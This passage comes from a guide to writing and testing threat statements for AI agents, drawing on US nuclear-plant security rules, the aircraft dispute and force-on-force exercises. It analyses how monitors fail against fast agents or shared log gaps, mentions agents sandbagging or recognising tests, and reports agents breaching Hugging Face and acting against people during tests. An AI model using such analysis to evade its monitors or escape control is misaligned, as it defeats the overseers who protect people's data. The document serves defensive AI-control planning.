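| Vehicle bomb | So large a bomb was improbable, police would probably detect it, and some sites lacked the land to keep it at a safe distance | The analysts reduced it to the size the industry had proposed, and the commissioners agreed |
| Weapons | One would make the plants' bullet-resistant shielding obsolete; another would cost $1 million to $7 million per site, then up to $2 million a year | The analysts dropped several, and the commissioners removed two more |
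| Violent insider | Defences would cost $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment and $5 million a year for staff | The analysts kept the entry, but the commissioners let plants reduce the likelihood through background checks, drug tests and similar measures |

The industry estimated that defending the country's 65 sites against that one weapon would cost $65 million to $455 million at first, and up to $130 million a year afterwards. It estimated that extra staff to guard against a violent insider would cost $325 million a year. The industry had a reason to make these estimates high. But it put the cost of all its security improvements since September 11 at just over $1.2 billion, so the disputed entries would have added substantially to its spending.

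The Commission imposed the result by order on April 29, 2003. Despite the deletions, plants had to prepare for more attackers, more kinds of weapons and a larger vehicle bomb than before. They added patrols, guard posts and barriers, and moved vehicle checks farther from the reactor. They had until October 29, 2004, to put their new security plans into effect.

GAO concluded that the process made the changes appear to depend on what the industry thought feasible rather than on the terrorist threat, though it did not find that the industry had dictated them. The Commission replied that its analysts had changed their recommendations after further study of the intelligence. It had asked for comments during the analysis, not after it, to respond faster to the increased threat. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, Brian took a harsher view of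 the same findings and called the industry's influence inappropriate.

The smaller vehicle bomb is hard to judge from outside because the analysts combined two kinds of reason for it. They said that attackers had rarely used larger ones, which is evidence about the adversary, and that including a larger one would not be reasonable or practical, which is a judgement about the defender. Nobody can tell how large the bomb would have been on the evidence alone.

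The two weapons that the commissioners removed are a clearer case. One had turned up in weapons caches in the United States. The other was easy to obtain and had appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The memorandum recording the decision didn't explain the removal, but the commissioners gave several reasons in their individual votes. One thought the weapons were typical of an enemy of the United States, and that plants are not responsible for defending against such an enemy. Another accepted that the weapons' use had become more likely, but wanted to know whether private guards could reasonably defend against them. A third would have kept both, and told GAO that the defence against one of them was affordable.

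GAO accepted that commissioners may consider what is reasonable for a private guard force, but complained that they had never agreed on what "reasonable" meant or whether it included cost. It recommended explicit criteria and a separate office to deal with the industry, so that the threat analysts would not have to. The Commission objected that detailed criteria would limit its discretion and that the voting record already contained the reasons for its decisions. It later changed how it handled feedback. According to a GAO follow-up, the threat analysts now give senior managers an initial assessment before seeking any feedback, and another branch evaluates the feedback first.

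The Commission would have done better to follow one commissioner's suggestion to keep the larger bomb in the threat and exempt the sites that did not have enough land. Every plant would then have faced the same assumed adversary, and each exemption would have been on record. Instead, the Commission reduced the bomb for every plant, including those with plenty of land.

### The dispute over aircraft

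The two citizen groups that sued over the secret 2003 orders never got a ruling on them. According to Public Citizen, one of the groups, the case became moot when the Commission agreed to write a public rule.

In July 2004, while that rule was in preparation, the Committee to Bridge the Gap petitioned for a design basis threat that matched the capabilities shown on September 11, plus a margin of safety. It also wanted each plant to build "beamhenges", frames of steel beams and cables that stand some distance from the important buildings and shield them from an airliner. The attorneys general of seven states supported the petition.

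Congress intervened the next year with the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which required the Commission to revise the design basis threat and consider twelve factors: the events of September 11; physical, cyber, biochemical and other threats; large coordinated teams; help from several employees; suicide attacks; attacks by water and air; large explosives and modern weapons; attackers with sophisticated knowledge of the plant; long-lasting fires; attacks on shipments of spent fuel; emergency planning; and theft of nuclear material.

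The law required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission only to "consider" them, so it could adopt none. The draft it published that November covered boats, suicidal attackers and insiders, but not aircraft. In about 820 of the 919 comments it received, people asked it to consider beamhenges or a similar barrier. The final rule of March 2007 still left out aircraft.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to include airliner attacks in the design basis threat because that standard covers only attackers "against which a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend". Shooting down an airliner takes fighter jets or missiles, which belong to the military. A guard company would also struggle to identify a hostile aircraft and get permission to fire in time, and the wreckage might fall on the plant's neighbours.

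The Commission argued that the public was still safe because other agencies had made hijackings much harder with reinforced cockpit doors, air marshals and better passenger screening, and because plants had been preparing since February 2002 to limit the damage from large fires and explosions. The Commission had studied a limited number of plants in detail and found it unlikely that an airliner would both damage the core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health.

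None of this fully addresses the case for beamhenges, which are steel frames and don't require missiles or permission to fire. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's record of the vote, *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* (2007), Commissioner Edward McGaffigan wrote that the frames would be exorbitantly expensive and add almost no protection to the measures already in place. He also thought that passive barriers belonged in a different rule, because this one described attackers.

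Four of the five commissioners approved the rule. The fifth, Gregory Jaczko, approved only part of it. He accepted the exclusion of aircraft used as weapons, since existing plants had measures to limit the damage, but he wanted new plants to be able to withstand a crash. He also wanted the threat to include attackers arriving by air and several vehicle bombs at once, and he repeated GAO's criticism that the Commission had no public criteria for deciding what the threat includes. In 2009, the Commission required companies applying to build new reactors to assess how well their designs would withstand an airliner crash.

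The citizen groups went back to court, joined by the State of New York. In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), Judges Hall and Thomas disagreed on whether the Commission had justified its decision. Hall, writing for the majority, upheld it. Hall compared an airliner to a missile because guards can still fight the people in a truck after it breaks through a gate, but after a plane crashes there is nobody left to fight. Hall also held that relying on other agencies to deal with a risk doesn't amount to ignoring it, and that the law requires adequate rather than absolute protection.

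Judge Thomas agreed that the Commission could use the "reasonable" test, but thought it had not justified its conclusion about aircraft. Studies in the public record, some of which the Commission itself had commissioned, warned that an airliner could badly damage some plants. The Commission had not rebutted or even mentioned these studies. It relied instead on other studies of its own, which the judges had not seen, even in private. Thomas also asked why the Commission had required barriers against truck bombs but would not consider them against aircraft.

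The majority asked only whether the Commission had acted arbitrarily, which is a lenient test, so it ruled that the Commission was allowed to set this level without deciding whether the level was wise. Thomas's objection is more useful than the ruling to anyone writing a threat statement. An authority can fairly leave out a threat because someone else will stop it or because the damage would be small, but it should then publish its answer to the contrary evidence.

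### Enemies of the state

American regulators had divided responsibility for defense between plants and the government long before 2001. A 1967 rule (10 CFR 50.13) exempts plants from having to protect themselves against attacks by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or another person. As the Congressional Research Service (2008) explains, officials feared that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida. A federal court upheld the rule in 1968, accepting that no plant could feasibly protect itself against every modern weapon and that the whole nation shares the risk of enemy attack.

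The industry later tried to use this exemption against much smaller threats. In 1994, after a car bomb at the World Trade Center and a driver's break-in at a nuclear plant, the Commission added vehicle bombs to the threat plants had to defend against. The industry had argued that such attackers were enemies of the state, but the Commission disagreed because building a vehicle barrier is far more practical than stopping a missile. The industry raised the exemption again in 2003, against the larger vehicle bomb and some of the weapons.

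In 2007, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission separated the design basis threat from the idea of an "enemy of the state". The design basis threat describes what attackers can do, regardless of who sends them. An attacker too strong for a plant's guards is beyond the design basis, but need not be an enemy of the state. This is sensible, since guards don't need to know who sent an attacker in order to respond. But the Commission did not define an "enemy of the state". Jaczko wanted a separate rule to define the term. He also wanted teams of federal, state and local police who would train at the plants and could retake one from attackers.

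Several commenters asked the Commission to mark where a plant's duty ends and the government's begins. The Commission replied that a fixed boundary was "neither possible nor desirable", and that plants and agencies should plan their responses together. It expected guards to keep fighting a force stronger than the design basis threat, but with gradually less effect. McGaffigan put the guard force at about 8,000 officers across 64 sites, or roughly 25 per site on each shift. He judged that attackers would need several times that number to be confident of success.

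A flexible boundary means that guards don't stop at a formal limit while they wait for the army. It also makes gaps harder to find, because each side can assume that the other has prepared for the borderline cases. The Commission partly dealt with this in March 2006 by holding an exercise with the military, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security to confirm who would do what if an aircraft attacked a plant. It also arranged for air defence commanders to warn plants about diverted aircraft in real time, so that operators could put the reactor into its safest state before an impact.

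### How far cost may lower the level

Under a 1987 American court ruling, the Commission may not consider cost when it decides what counts as adequate protection, but it may when it asks for more than that. In 1994 it classed the defences against vehicle bombs as beyond adequate protection and weighed their costs against their benefits.

In 2007 the Commission said that it had not considered cost in setting the level, though it might do so in deciding the details of how plants should meet it. The appeals court found nothing in the record to contradict this. But GAO's account of the 2003 votes casts some doubt on that separation, because the commissioners had asked for a study of what it would cost to defend against one of the weapons they removed. The 2007 rule kept similar requirements, so any effect of cost on the 2003 level could have carried over.

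The two-part rule is still a good one for a company to copy. At the payroll company, cost should not lower the level for high-grade losses, such as the exposure of forty thousand people's bank details, but it can lower the level for low-grade losses. If agents delete a scratch folder a hundred times a year, and each deletion costs $400 in lost work, the losses come to $40,000 a year. A control that costs $60,000 a year to prevent them is not worth buying, and the company can record that in writing.

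### How AI organisations state a level

AI developers also have to say which attackers they plan for, and most of their statements concern people who might steal model weights. RAND's 2024 report on the subject is the most specific. It describes five "operational capacities", each defined by the effort behind an attack:

| Capacity | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
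| 1 | Amateur | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state cyber agency, routine operation | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND matches each attacker capacity with a security level. A company at level 3 can probably stop an attack of the third capacity, but should not count on stopping one of the fourth. A description like "ten people, several months and a million dollars" is much more useful to an engineer than the IAEA's "high" funding.

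The payroll company's agent doesn't fit this scale. On Thursday it worked alone for eleven hours at very little cost, which would put it in the first row. But it started with working credentials inside the company, which an outside amateur would not have. A scale for agents would need to list access first, then hours of effort, number of copies and the hardest task the model can complete.

Company frameworks vary in how clearly they specify which attackers they cover. Google DeepMind links its capability thresholds to RAND's security levels, so a reader can look up the intended attacker. Anthropic lists attackers by type in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the May 2025 version, the ASL-3 standard covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees, among others, but excluded states that target the company specifically. That month, Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated"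 insiders, who include people with lasting access to the systems that process model weights. A similar exclusion in a threat statement for agents would be a serious mistake, because an agent that works on those systems every day has that access.

xAI wrote in its 2025 framework that its security was good enough to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. This phrase has attracted criticism, and it is too vague to test. A teenager with a grudge and a crime syndicate with a million dollars are both motivated non-state actors, but they are two rows apart in RAND's table.

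Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers who sign it define a security goal, meaning the attackers their security should stop. The goal must cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. A draft from earlier that year named RAND's third level as the minimum, but the final text lets the developer decide how strong to assume each attacker is. The code counts a model that copies itself out or commits sabotage as an insider threat. That brings it closer to a threat statement for agents than the other documents, although its security goal mainly concerns protecting model weights.

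### Who responds when an agent exceeds the level

When the Commission left aircraft out of the design basis threat, it could name the agencies that would deal with them, and it had rehearsed with several. An operator of software agents has fewer organizations to call on, and which ones can help depends on the kind of incident.

After an accident, the operator can usually handle most of the recovery itself. If the payroll company's agent destroys more than the backups can restore, the company can hire specialists, ask its bank to recall payments and claim on its insurance. It should arrange all of this beforehand, but it does not need new institutions.

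An agent that attacks outsiders is harder to deal with, whether it is following planted instructions or pursuing its own task. Police and national cyber agencies respond to break-ins, but they expect a human attacker. The victim may not know that an agent is responsible, and the operator may not know that the agent is its own. In July, for example, OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. The operator can switch off an agent on its own machines faster than the victim or a public agency can, but someone must first connect the attack to the agent. Researchers at RAND have urged governments and developers to agree in advance on how to detect such incidents and whom to alert.

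The hardest case is an agent that nobody can recall, such as a copy running on machines in several countries. RAND has examined last resorts against an AI system that has escaped control worldwide, including shutting down the internet and setting off a high-altitude nuclear explosion to create an electromagnetic pulse. Both would do enormous damage and might not work. Even for much smaller escapes, no public body appears to have accepted the job of finding the copies and getting them switched off. It is also unclear who could order a hosting company abroad to act within hours, or who would pay if an innocent customer's machines went down too. Incident-reporting duties, like those in the EU's code, help regulators learn what happened but don't provide a team to stop an escape.

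The payroll company therefore cannot use the Commission's argument about aircraft. A nuclear plant has no say over which planes fly near it, but the company decides whether its agent can reach the bank details at all. If it can't reasonably defend them against a highly skilled agent, and nobody else has agreed to, it can still take away the access. The company should treat a threat it can't defend against as a reason to change the agent's job, not to assume a weaker agent.

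### A procedure for choosing the level

The company can set the level in six steps, separately for each grade of loss.

1. **Record the evidence.** For each attribute, the analysts write down the strongest credible value so far. For persistence, this might be the 34 hours of active work in the longest of the runs that Anthropic examined, rather than the 11 hours in the company's own log. They finish this before anyone discusses the price of a defence.
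2. **Add a margin.** The margin should cover whatever may change before the next review, as well as any abilities that the tests may have missed.
3. **Check what the company can defend against.** For each entry, engineers say whether they can stop such an agent, and how they know.
4. **Deal with the remainder.** If they can't stop it, the company reduces the agent's access or finds someone who will respond. That party has to agree in writing, provide a contact who answers at three in the morning and take part in a rehearsal. For high-grade losses, the company removes the access if nobody agrees.
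5. **Consider cost.** The company may now lower the level for lesser losses. It keeps the original figure next to the new one, with a reason.
6. **Sign it.** A named person who can stop the agent accepts the level and whatever remains above it.

The second step needs some arithmetic. Suppose the length of task that agents can complete doubles every d months, and the statement has to last t months. The margin must then be at least

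2^(t/d)

just to keep up. If ability doubles every four months, a statement that has to last a year needs a margin of 2³, or 8. If today's model can carry out a break-in that would take a skilled person five hours, the company should plan for one that would take forty. If the company reviews the statement every three months, the margin falls to about 1.7, or eight and a half hours. Frequent reviews are therefore a cheap substitute for some of the margin, provided that engineers can also improve the defences in that time. The formula assumes smooth progress, though, and a new model can bring a sudden jump. The company should keep some extra margin for that, or test each new model before it gets the old one's access.

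Not every attribute needs a large margin. The number of copies of an agent can have a small one if only the company's staff can start new copies, because it will grow only when they decide it should. Skill and persistence need a larger margin because they can increase with a model update that nobody at the company chose.

A level that someone has quietly set by budget often gives itself away. These are some of the signs:

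- The assumed agent is exactly as strong as the one that the existing controls can stop. If the log reader checks every twelve hours and the statement assumes an agent that needs thirteen, somebody probably started with the log reader.
- An entry became weaker between drafts, and the file contains a cost estimate from that week but no new evidence about agents.
- The team that would pay for the defences commented before the analysts had finished. The Commission's experience in 2003 shows how hard it is afterwards to prove that this made no difference.
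- The statement excludes agents by label, such as "malicious" or "rogue", without saying what they can do. An agent with the same skills and a harmless label can then cause the loss that the company meant to prevent.
- Words like "reasonable" appear without criteria, and the people who approved the level give different explanations of what they meant.
- The statement assigns everything above the level to "the authorities" or "the supplier", and nobody has telephoned either of them.

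## Step five: turn the statement into scenarios and test the system against them

The payroll company has now written down how capable an agent it must withstand. To test the containment system, its engineers need to turn that table of attributes into scenarios, which are specific sequences of events in which such an agent causes one of the losses on the list. They must then check whether the system would stop each one in time.

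### From attributes to scenarios

The IAEA advises authorities to cover every credible combination of attributes in the threat statement, including insiders who help outsiders and computer attacks that support physical ones. Each scenario should give the path the adversary would probably take, the time it would need to get past each barrier, and the chance of detection along the way, allowing for the adversary's efforts to avoid it.

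The easiest way to build a scenario is to start with a loss and work backwards. Suppose the company picks the exposure of forty thousand people's bank details. To cause this, the coding agent would have to gain access that its own account lacks, reach the live payroll database and copy the records outside the company. These are the three stages of the scenario, and the agent's attributes fill in the details. Access determines where the agent starts, skill determines which barriers it can get past, and speed determines how long each stage takes. Concealment and knowledge of the defences lower the chance of detection, while persistence and the number of copies determine how often the agent can try.

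Engineers should measure these figures where possible. They can time the stages in test runs, plant known violations to see how many the monitors catch, and phone the on-call engineer at three in the morning to see how long a response takes. Averages would hide the bad cases, so the scenario should combine a fast agent with a slow response.

Even a small company could list hundreds of combinations. After a rough calculation, it can drop most of them and keep the few paths by which an agent is most likely to cause each high-grade loss.

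### Why an alarm can come too late

Detection prevents a loss only if enough time remains to respond. Suppose the three stages take the agent 30, 40 and 20 minutes, and a monitor may detect each one as it begins. After an alert, the on-call engineer needs 45 minutes to wake up, understand the problem and cut off the agent's access.

| Stage | Time needed | Chance of detection at the start | Time left before the loss | Is a 45-minute response in time? |
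|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain extra access | 30 minutes | 0.5 | 90 minutes | Yes |
| Reach the live database | 40 minutes | 0.6 | 60 minutes | Yes |
| Copy the records out | 20 minutes | 0.8 | 20 minutes | No |

The agent succeeds if the first two monitors both miss it, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. The chance of stopping it is therefore

1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8

The third monitor is the best of the three, but it doesn't improve the chance, because the records are gone 25 minutes before the engineer can act. Even a perfect monitor there would leave the chance at 0.8. If the monitors raised alerts at the end of each stage instead of the start, only the first alert would be in time, and the chance would fall to 0.5.

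If a new model does everything ten times as fast, the whole attempt takes nine minutes, every alert comes too late for a 45-minute response, and the chance of stopping the agent is 0. A smaller speedup can have the same effect. The second alert comes too late once the agent is more than a third faster, and the first does too once it is more than twice as fast. A single model update could therefore make the monitoring useless for this scenario, even though every monitor would still work as well as before.

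With an automatic stop that takes one minute, all three alerts are in time, even against the faster agent, which still needs two minutes for the last stage:

1 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.96

Automatic stops also interrupt harmless jobs. If each of the three monitors wrongly flags 1% of these jobs, about 3% will be stopped unnecessarily. For the payroll company, with its fifty runs a day, that is one or two stops a day, which an engineer can easily sort out. An operator with 100,000 runs a day would have about 3,000.

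The company could instead hold any large transfer of records for an hour before it leaves the network. The hold lasts an hour however fast the agent works, so all three alerts leave the engineer enough time, and the chance is again 0.96. This only works if the agent can't release the transfer itself. It also doesn't prevent losses inside the network, such as a deleted database.

Engineers have to repeat the calculation for each path. Suppose the coding agent could also get the records out through the email agent, in two stages of 10 and 15 minutes, with detection chances of 0.7 and 0.9. The monitors would detect 97% of attempts, but each attempt takes only 25 minutes, so a 45-minute response would stop none of them. Someone who looked only at the detection rate might spend the budget on the first path instead.

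### When the monitors fail together

Multiplying these probabilities assumes that the monitors fail independently, so that a miss at one stage doesn't change the chance of a miss at the next. That may be roughly true of an agent that isn't trying to hide, but a deliberate agent can look for a weakness that the monitors share. If all three read the same log, one gap in the log could hide every stage.

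Suppose one attempt in four exploits such a shared weakness, and the monitors catch 96% of the rest. The chance of stopping an attempt falls from 0.96 to 0.75 × 0.96, or 0.72. If the agent knows of the weakness and uses it every time, the chance is 0. The IAEA similarly notes that computer attacks on nuclear sites may be unable to cause a theft by themselves but can weaken the measures that detect, delay and respond to one.

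Even if the chance of stopping each attempt is 0.96, the chance that at least one of seventeen independent attempts succeeds is about half, assuming nothing changes between them. The company should therefore respond to a stopped attempt by pausing every copy of the agent until someone understands what happened, because restarting the job gives the agent another try.

### What mock attacks on nuclear plants found

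Calculations like these depend on guesses about how people and equipment will behave, so nuclear regulators also stage force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attacking team tries to defeat a site's guards. American inspectors first spend a week touring the plant and playing out attacks on a model. They write the scenarios with advice from special forces soldiers. According to the NRC, the plant then has two weeks to prepare, and can object to anything it considers unrealistic or stronger than the design basis threat. The mock attackers use laser equipment and blank ammunition, and try to reach a full target set and simulate destroying it.

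By 1998, the mock attackers had succeeded at 27 of the 57 plants tested (47%), Lyman recounts, even though the owners had strengthened security for the tests. The plants might well have done worse against an unannounced attack.

Guards have done much better since the NRC relaunched the exercises in 2004. Lyman puts the later failure rate at about 5 to 10% of plants a year. Official figures are at the low end of that range or below it. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) reports that in 2012, mock attackers destroyed or damaged a complete target set in one exercise during 23 inspections. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, reports two failures in 33 exercises (6%), and zero to two failures a year since 2018.

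The improvement is probably real, since the NRC had raised the assumed threat in the meantime. But it had also redesigned the tests, so the two periods aren't strictly comparable. The results are also better evidence about the industry as a whole than about any one plant. A plant that would lose one attack in five has an 80% chance of winning one exercise and a 64% chance of winning two out of two.

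The exercises remain useful despite the low failure rate. The NRC says they still reveal weaknesses that inspectors could not easily have found by reading security plans, and that this happens even at plants that have been through several exercises.

### Who should run the tests

The nuclear industry has wanted to run these tests itself since the 1990s. After the embarrassing early results, it pressed the NRC to end the programme, and the NRC did so in the summer of 1998. David Orrik, a former Navy SEAL who led the testing team, filed a formal objection. The dispute reached the press, and the NRC had to restore the tests. The Nuclear Energy Institute then proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC watched. Orrik called this "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". Lyman writes that the NRC was about to adopt the proposal when the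 attacks of September 11 made it politically impossible.

In 2005 Congress required force-on-force exercises at least once every three years. The exercises must simulate the design basis threat as far as practicable, and the NRC must mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results.

Twenty-one years later, the industry has largely got its way. In February 2026, the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) suggested two exercises per inspection, because a single one may end quickly or test only one line of attack. NRC staff would choose the targets, routes and attributes, and plants could write the detailed scenarios, subject to approval. The commissioners went further in April. According to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the agency will conduct one exercise per inspection until the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, and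 then observe a single exercise that the plant conducts. Lyman points out that the staff had not offered the commissioners this option.

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025) presents the industry's case against separate NRC-led exercises. Plants already hold regular exercises that the NRC evaluates, so the NRC-led ones duplicate work. Preparing for one temporarily doubles the security staff, and the agency could save thousands of hours without them. The institute expects NRC oversight and independent mock attackers to keep the plants' exercises rigorous.

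NRC official Jeremy Groom defended the changes in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He said plants know their buildings better than the NRC does, which should make the scenarios more realistic, and that the agency would still pick the target. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says the wider overhaul keeps the goals of security inspection while using about half the resources.

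Critics think plants will arrange tests they can pass. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman compared the future exercises to professional wrestling and argued that the conflict of interest violates the law. An earlier article by the group, *Nuclear Plant Security on the 15th Anniversary of 9/11*, noted that even William Ostendorff, a former commissioner who otherwise sympathized with the industry's position, had not supported owner-run tests.

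The NRC's background paper gives the critics some support. It lists three safeguards against conflicts of interest: independent mock attackers, standard laser equipment that the agency provides, and scenarios that the agency writes. None of them applies when the NRC only observes a plant's exercise. The commissioners have asked for a transition plan by June 2028, so the agency may still find replacements for them.

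Who employs the attackers may matter less than the other two safeguards. Industry bodies already manage the teams that attack plants in NRC-led exercises, and an earlier NRC paper found no indication of an actual conflict of interest in the Nuclear Energy Institute's team. But the agency's inspectors and military advisers oversee these teams, and the agency has written the scenarios and judged the results. An organisation that does all of this itself can make a test easier without anyone cheating, for example by choosing the attack it has rehearsed most.

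The NRC staff also plans to limit how many attributes of the design basis threat a single scenario can contain, using a scoring method the industry is developing. This could keep scenarios from becoming absurdly complicated. But if no exercise combines the hardest attributes, nobody will learn whether the guards can handle them together. The staff admits people may conclude that exercises no longer test the full threat.

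### How much proof is enough

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed replacing "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" a year after the Nuclear Energy Institute asked for the wording to be revised. The Commission decided in 2016 that the two phrases mean the same thing, and the agency's report to Congress already describes the security standard as reasonable assurance. If the phrases do mean the same thing, the change makes little difference in law. It could still matter in practice, because a manager deciding whether to pay for another guard post may well take "reasonable" to be less demanding than "high".

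Neither phrase comes with a number, so no series of exercises can show that a plant meets the standard. A nuclear regulator could hardly set a useful number. A plant would have to win 29 exercises in a row before the regulator could be 95% confident that it would stop at least nine attacks in ten, by the same calculation as for clean test records. At one exercise every three years, that would take more than eighty years.

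An operator of software agents could run 29 tests in an afternoon. If the system stops the agent in all of them, the operator can replace "secure" with a claim such as "95% confident of stopping at least nine attempts in ten by the agent described in this statement". To claim 99 attempts in a hundred, it needs 299 successes in a row. These figures assume that the runs are independent and represent the scenario fairly. Singh and colleagues warn against reading the results of a bounded test as a guarantee about deployment. In their hypothetical example, a robot controller passes many simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact in the real world, because the simulator's clock lacked the small delays of real equipment. At the payroll company, a simulated response might similarly leave out the ten minutes it takes an engineer to find a laptop.

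### Who plays the agent

Watching an agent do ordinary tasks helps to show what it tends to do, but if the agent never tries to get past the barrier, the company learns nothing about the barrier. To test the barrier, someone has to attack it, either an agent instructed to do so or a person using the agent's credentials.

An instructed agent may refuse, or try less hard than it could, which will make the barrier look stronger than it is. Testers can check for this by running the same scenario in a copy of the system with the barrier removed. If the agent still fails to reach the target, its failure in the main test is only weak evidence that the barrier works.

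The threat statement also assumes an agent more capable than today's, so no such agent is available for the test. Testers can make up some of the difference by giving a current agent a head start. They might begin at the second stage, with the extra access already granted, and give the agent the threat statement and the annex. A more skilled person can take over from the agent for the hardest parts.

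The engineers who built the containment system can help with all this, as plant staff do, but someone else should choose the scenario and judge the result. In a small company, that could be an outside auditor or a client's security team. The US Department of Energy's assessors pick from a catalogue of approved scenarios for each site. The payroll company could keep a similar catalogue and let the auditor draw from it, as long as the scenarios together cover every attribute at its full level and some combine the hardest attributes.

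### Advance notice

A nuclear plant needs advance notice of an exercise because its armed guards might otherwise mistake it for a real attack and shoot someone. Most agent tests don't carry that danger, so the company can surprise its on-call engineer. A few people still have to know, including someone who can tell the engineer it is a drill before anyone calls the police or shuts down payroll on payday.

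A notified test is still useful for finding broken equipment and unclear instructions, but the company should not use the response time from that test in the calculation. An engineer who is waiting for an alert might cut off the agent in ten minutes, and all three alerts in the original example would then be in time. If the same engineer is asleep and needs 45 minutes, the chance of stopping the agent is 0.8 rather than 0.96.

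The agent may also recognise that it is being tested, which is a harder problem because nobody can prevent it with certainty. This matters much more in tests of what an agent does on its own initiative than in tests where it is told to play the attacker, which are still valid if the agent knows about the test but tries its best.

### What counts as a pass

The NRC has used four results, which suit agent tests well with small changes:

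- **Effective:** the defenders protected the target by following their plan. At the payroll company, the monitors raise an alert and the engineer cuts off the agent before it copies any records.
- **Marginal:** they prevented the loss, but the attackers got part of the way. The agent reaches the live database, and the engineer stops it there.
- **Ineffective:** the attackers achieved their aim.
- **Indeterminate:** something distorted the exercise, so nobody can tell. This includes a case in which the guards win by methods that are not in the plan.

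The last category prevents the company from counting a lucky detection as a success. If an engineer working late notices the agent by chance, the company avoids the loss but has no evidence that its system works. It should fix the test and run it again.

The NRC is now dropping the labels. Its staff argues that they encourage a win-or-lose mentality and disputes over scenarios, and that the artificial conditions of an exercise can distort the result. People learn more from a test when they aren't defending their reputations. The labels also had mild consequences, since every failure from 2018 to 2025 led only to a finding of "very low" significance. But without the labels, the annual report to Congress will no longer contain formal results, and outsiders won't be able to work out a failure rate. The payroll company could avoid this trade-off by reporting every result to the board and agreeing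 beforehand that nobody's bonus depends on the results.

Testers should also record when each stage of the scenario began, which monitors detected it and when the response took effect. The estimates in the calculation need regular correction, and they remain uncertain after only a few tests. If a monitor catches 16 of 20 attempts, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%.

### When the test causes the harm

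A failed force-on-force exercise releases no radiation, because the weapons and explosives are simulated and a second group of guards keeps protecting the plant. Agent tests have been less safe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested, and so were the agents at AISI that acted against real people for three days before anyone noticed.

Testing is dangerous partly because the best evidence about a barrier comes from attacking the real one, and a failure there causes real losses. The company should therefore run its attacking agents against a copy of the payroll system that contains invented bank details. It should surround the copy with a second barrier that works differently from the one under test and leaves no route to the internet or the live database. Someone with the authority and the means to stop the test should watch it as it happens, and the machines should shut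 down automatically when the time is up.

Tests on a copy of the system can miss some flaws. For example, the setting that a contractor left open in the spring may exist only in the live system. To test the live system, the company can plant a record for an invented customer and ask a human tester to reach only that record. If the tester comes across real salaries, a human is more likely to stop and report it than an agent instructed to attack.

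The test can also leave things behind, such as working passwords, extra accounts or notes that a later agent might find. Someone should list these before the test begins and remove them afterwards. The results should be stored on a system the tested agent can't write to.

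## Step six: keep the statement current

A good test result shows that the payroll company can stop the agent described in its threat statement. The result becomes less useful as real agents become more capable than the one described, or as engineers give them access that the statement leaves out. The company therefore has to decide when to review the statement and what to do if something changes sooner.

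### How nuclear authorities review theirs

The IAEA suggests a review, for example every 12 to 18 months, that follows the same process as the original threat assessment. Authorities revise the assessment if it no longer covers every credible threat, and they revise the design basis threat if the assessment has changed fundamentally.

Some events justify an earlier review:

- an attack or other event, at home or abroad, that changes the threat, even if it has nothing to do with nuclear material;
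- a change in law or policy that moves responsibility from one body to another;
- a change at a site that could make an attack worse, such as a switch to more highly enriched fuel;
- a proposal from an authority, a technical organisation or an operator.

A review may still be too slow if adversaries turn out to have a dangerous new ability. In that case, the IAEA expects the state to act immediately and to have a way of warning operators before reassessing the whole threat. An operator who hears of such an ability informally should report it, so that the authorities can judge how credible and urgent the information is.

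The agency also suggests preparing a set of raised threat levels, each with extra measures for operators to apply, so that nobody has to design a response during an emergency. For example, a site might double its patrols at one level and stop all deliveries at the next.

### How long American revisions took

The United States has revised its public threat statement only a few times since 1979:

| Revision | What prompted it | Time taken |
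|---|---|---|
| Rule of 1979 | First version in the regulations | No earlier version to measure from |
| Vehicle rule, August 1, 1994 | A break-in and a bombing in February 1993 | 17 months |
| Order of April 29, 2003 | The attacks of September 11, 2001 | Nearly 20 months, plus 18 more until the Commission had approved the plants' new plans |
| Rule of March 19, 2007 | The Energy Policy Act of August 8, 2005 | 19 months, or five and a half years from September 11 |

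In February 1993, a driver broke into the Three Mile Island plant and a van bomb exploded under the World Trade Center. On June 29, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered its staff to write a new rule (Taylor, 1994, *Amendments to 10 CFR Part 73*). By September, the work was on an "expedited schedule" (Miraglia, 1993, *Proposed Rule for Protection Against Malevolent Use of Vehicles*). The rule still came out thirteen months after the order (NRC, 1994, *Protection Against Malevolent Use of Vehicles at Nuclear Power Plants*).

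A vehicle bomb had already killed 241 American service members in Beirut in October 1983, almost eleven years before the rule. Under the IAEA's current advice, that attack would have been a reason for a review, although it happened abroad and had no connection with nuclear power.

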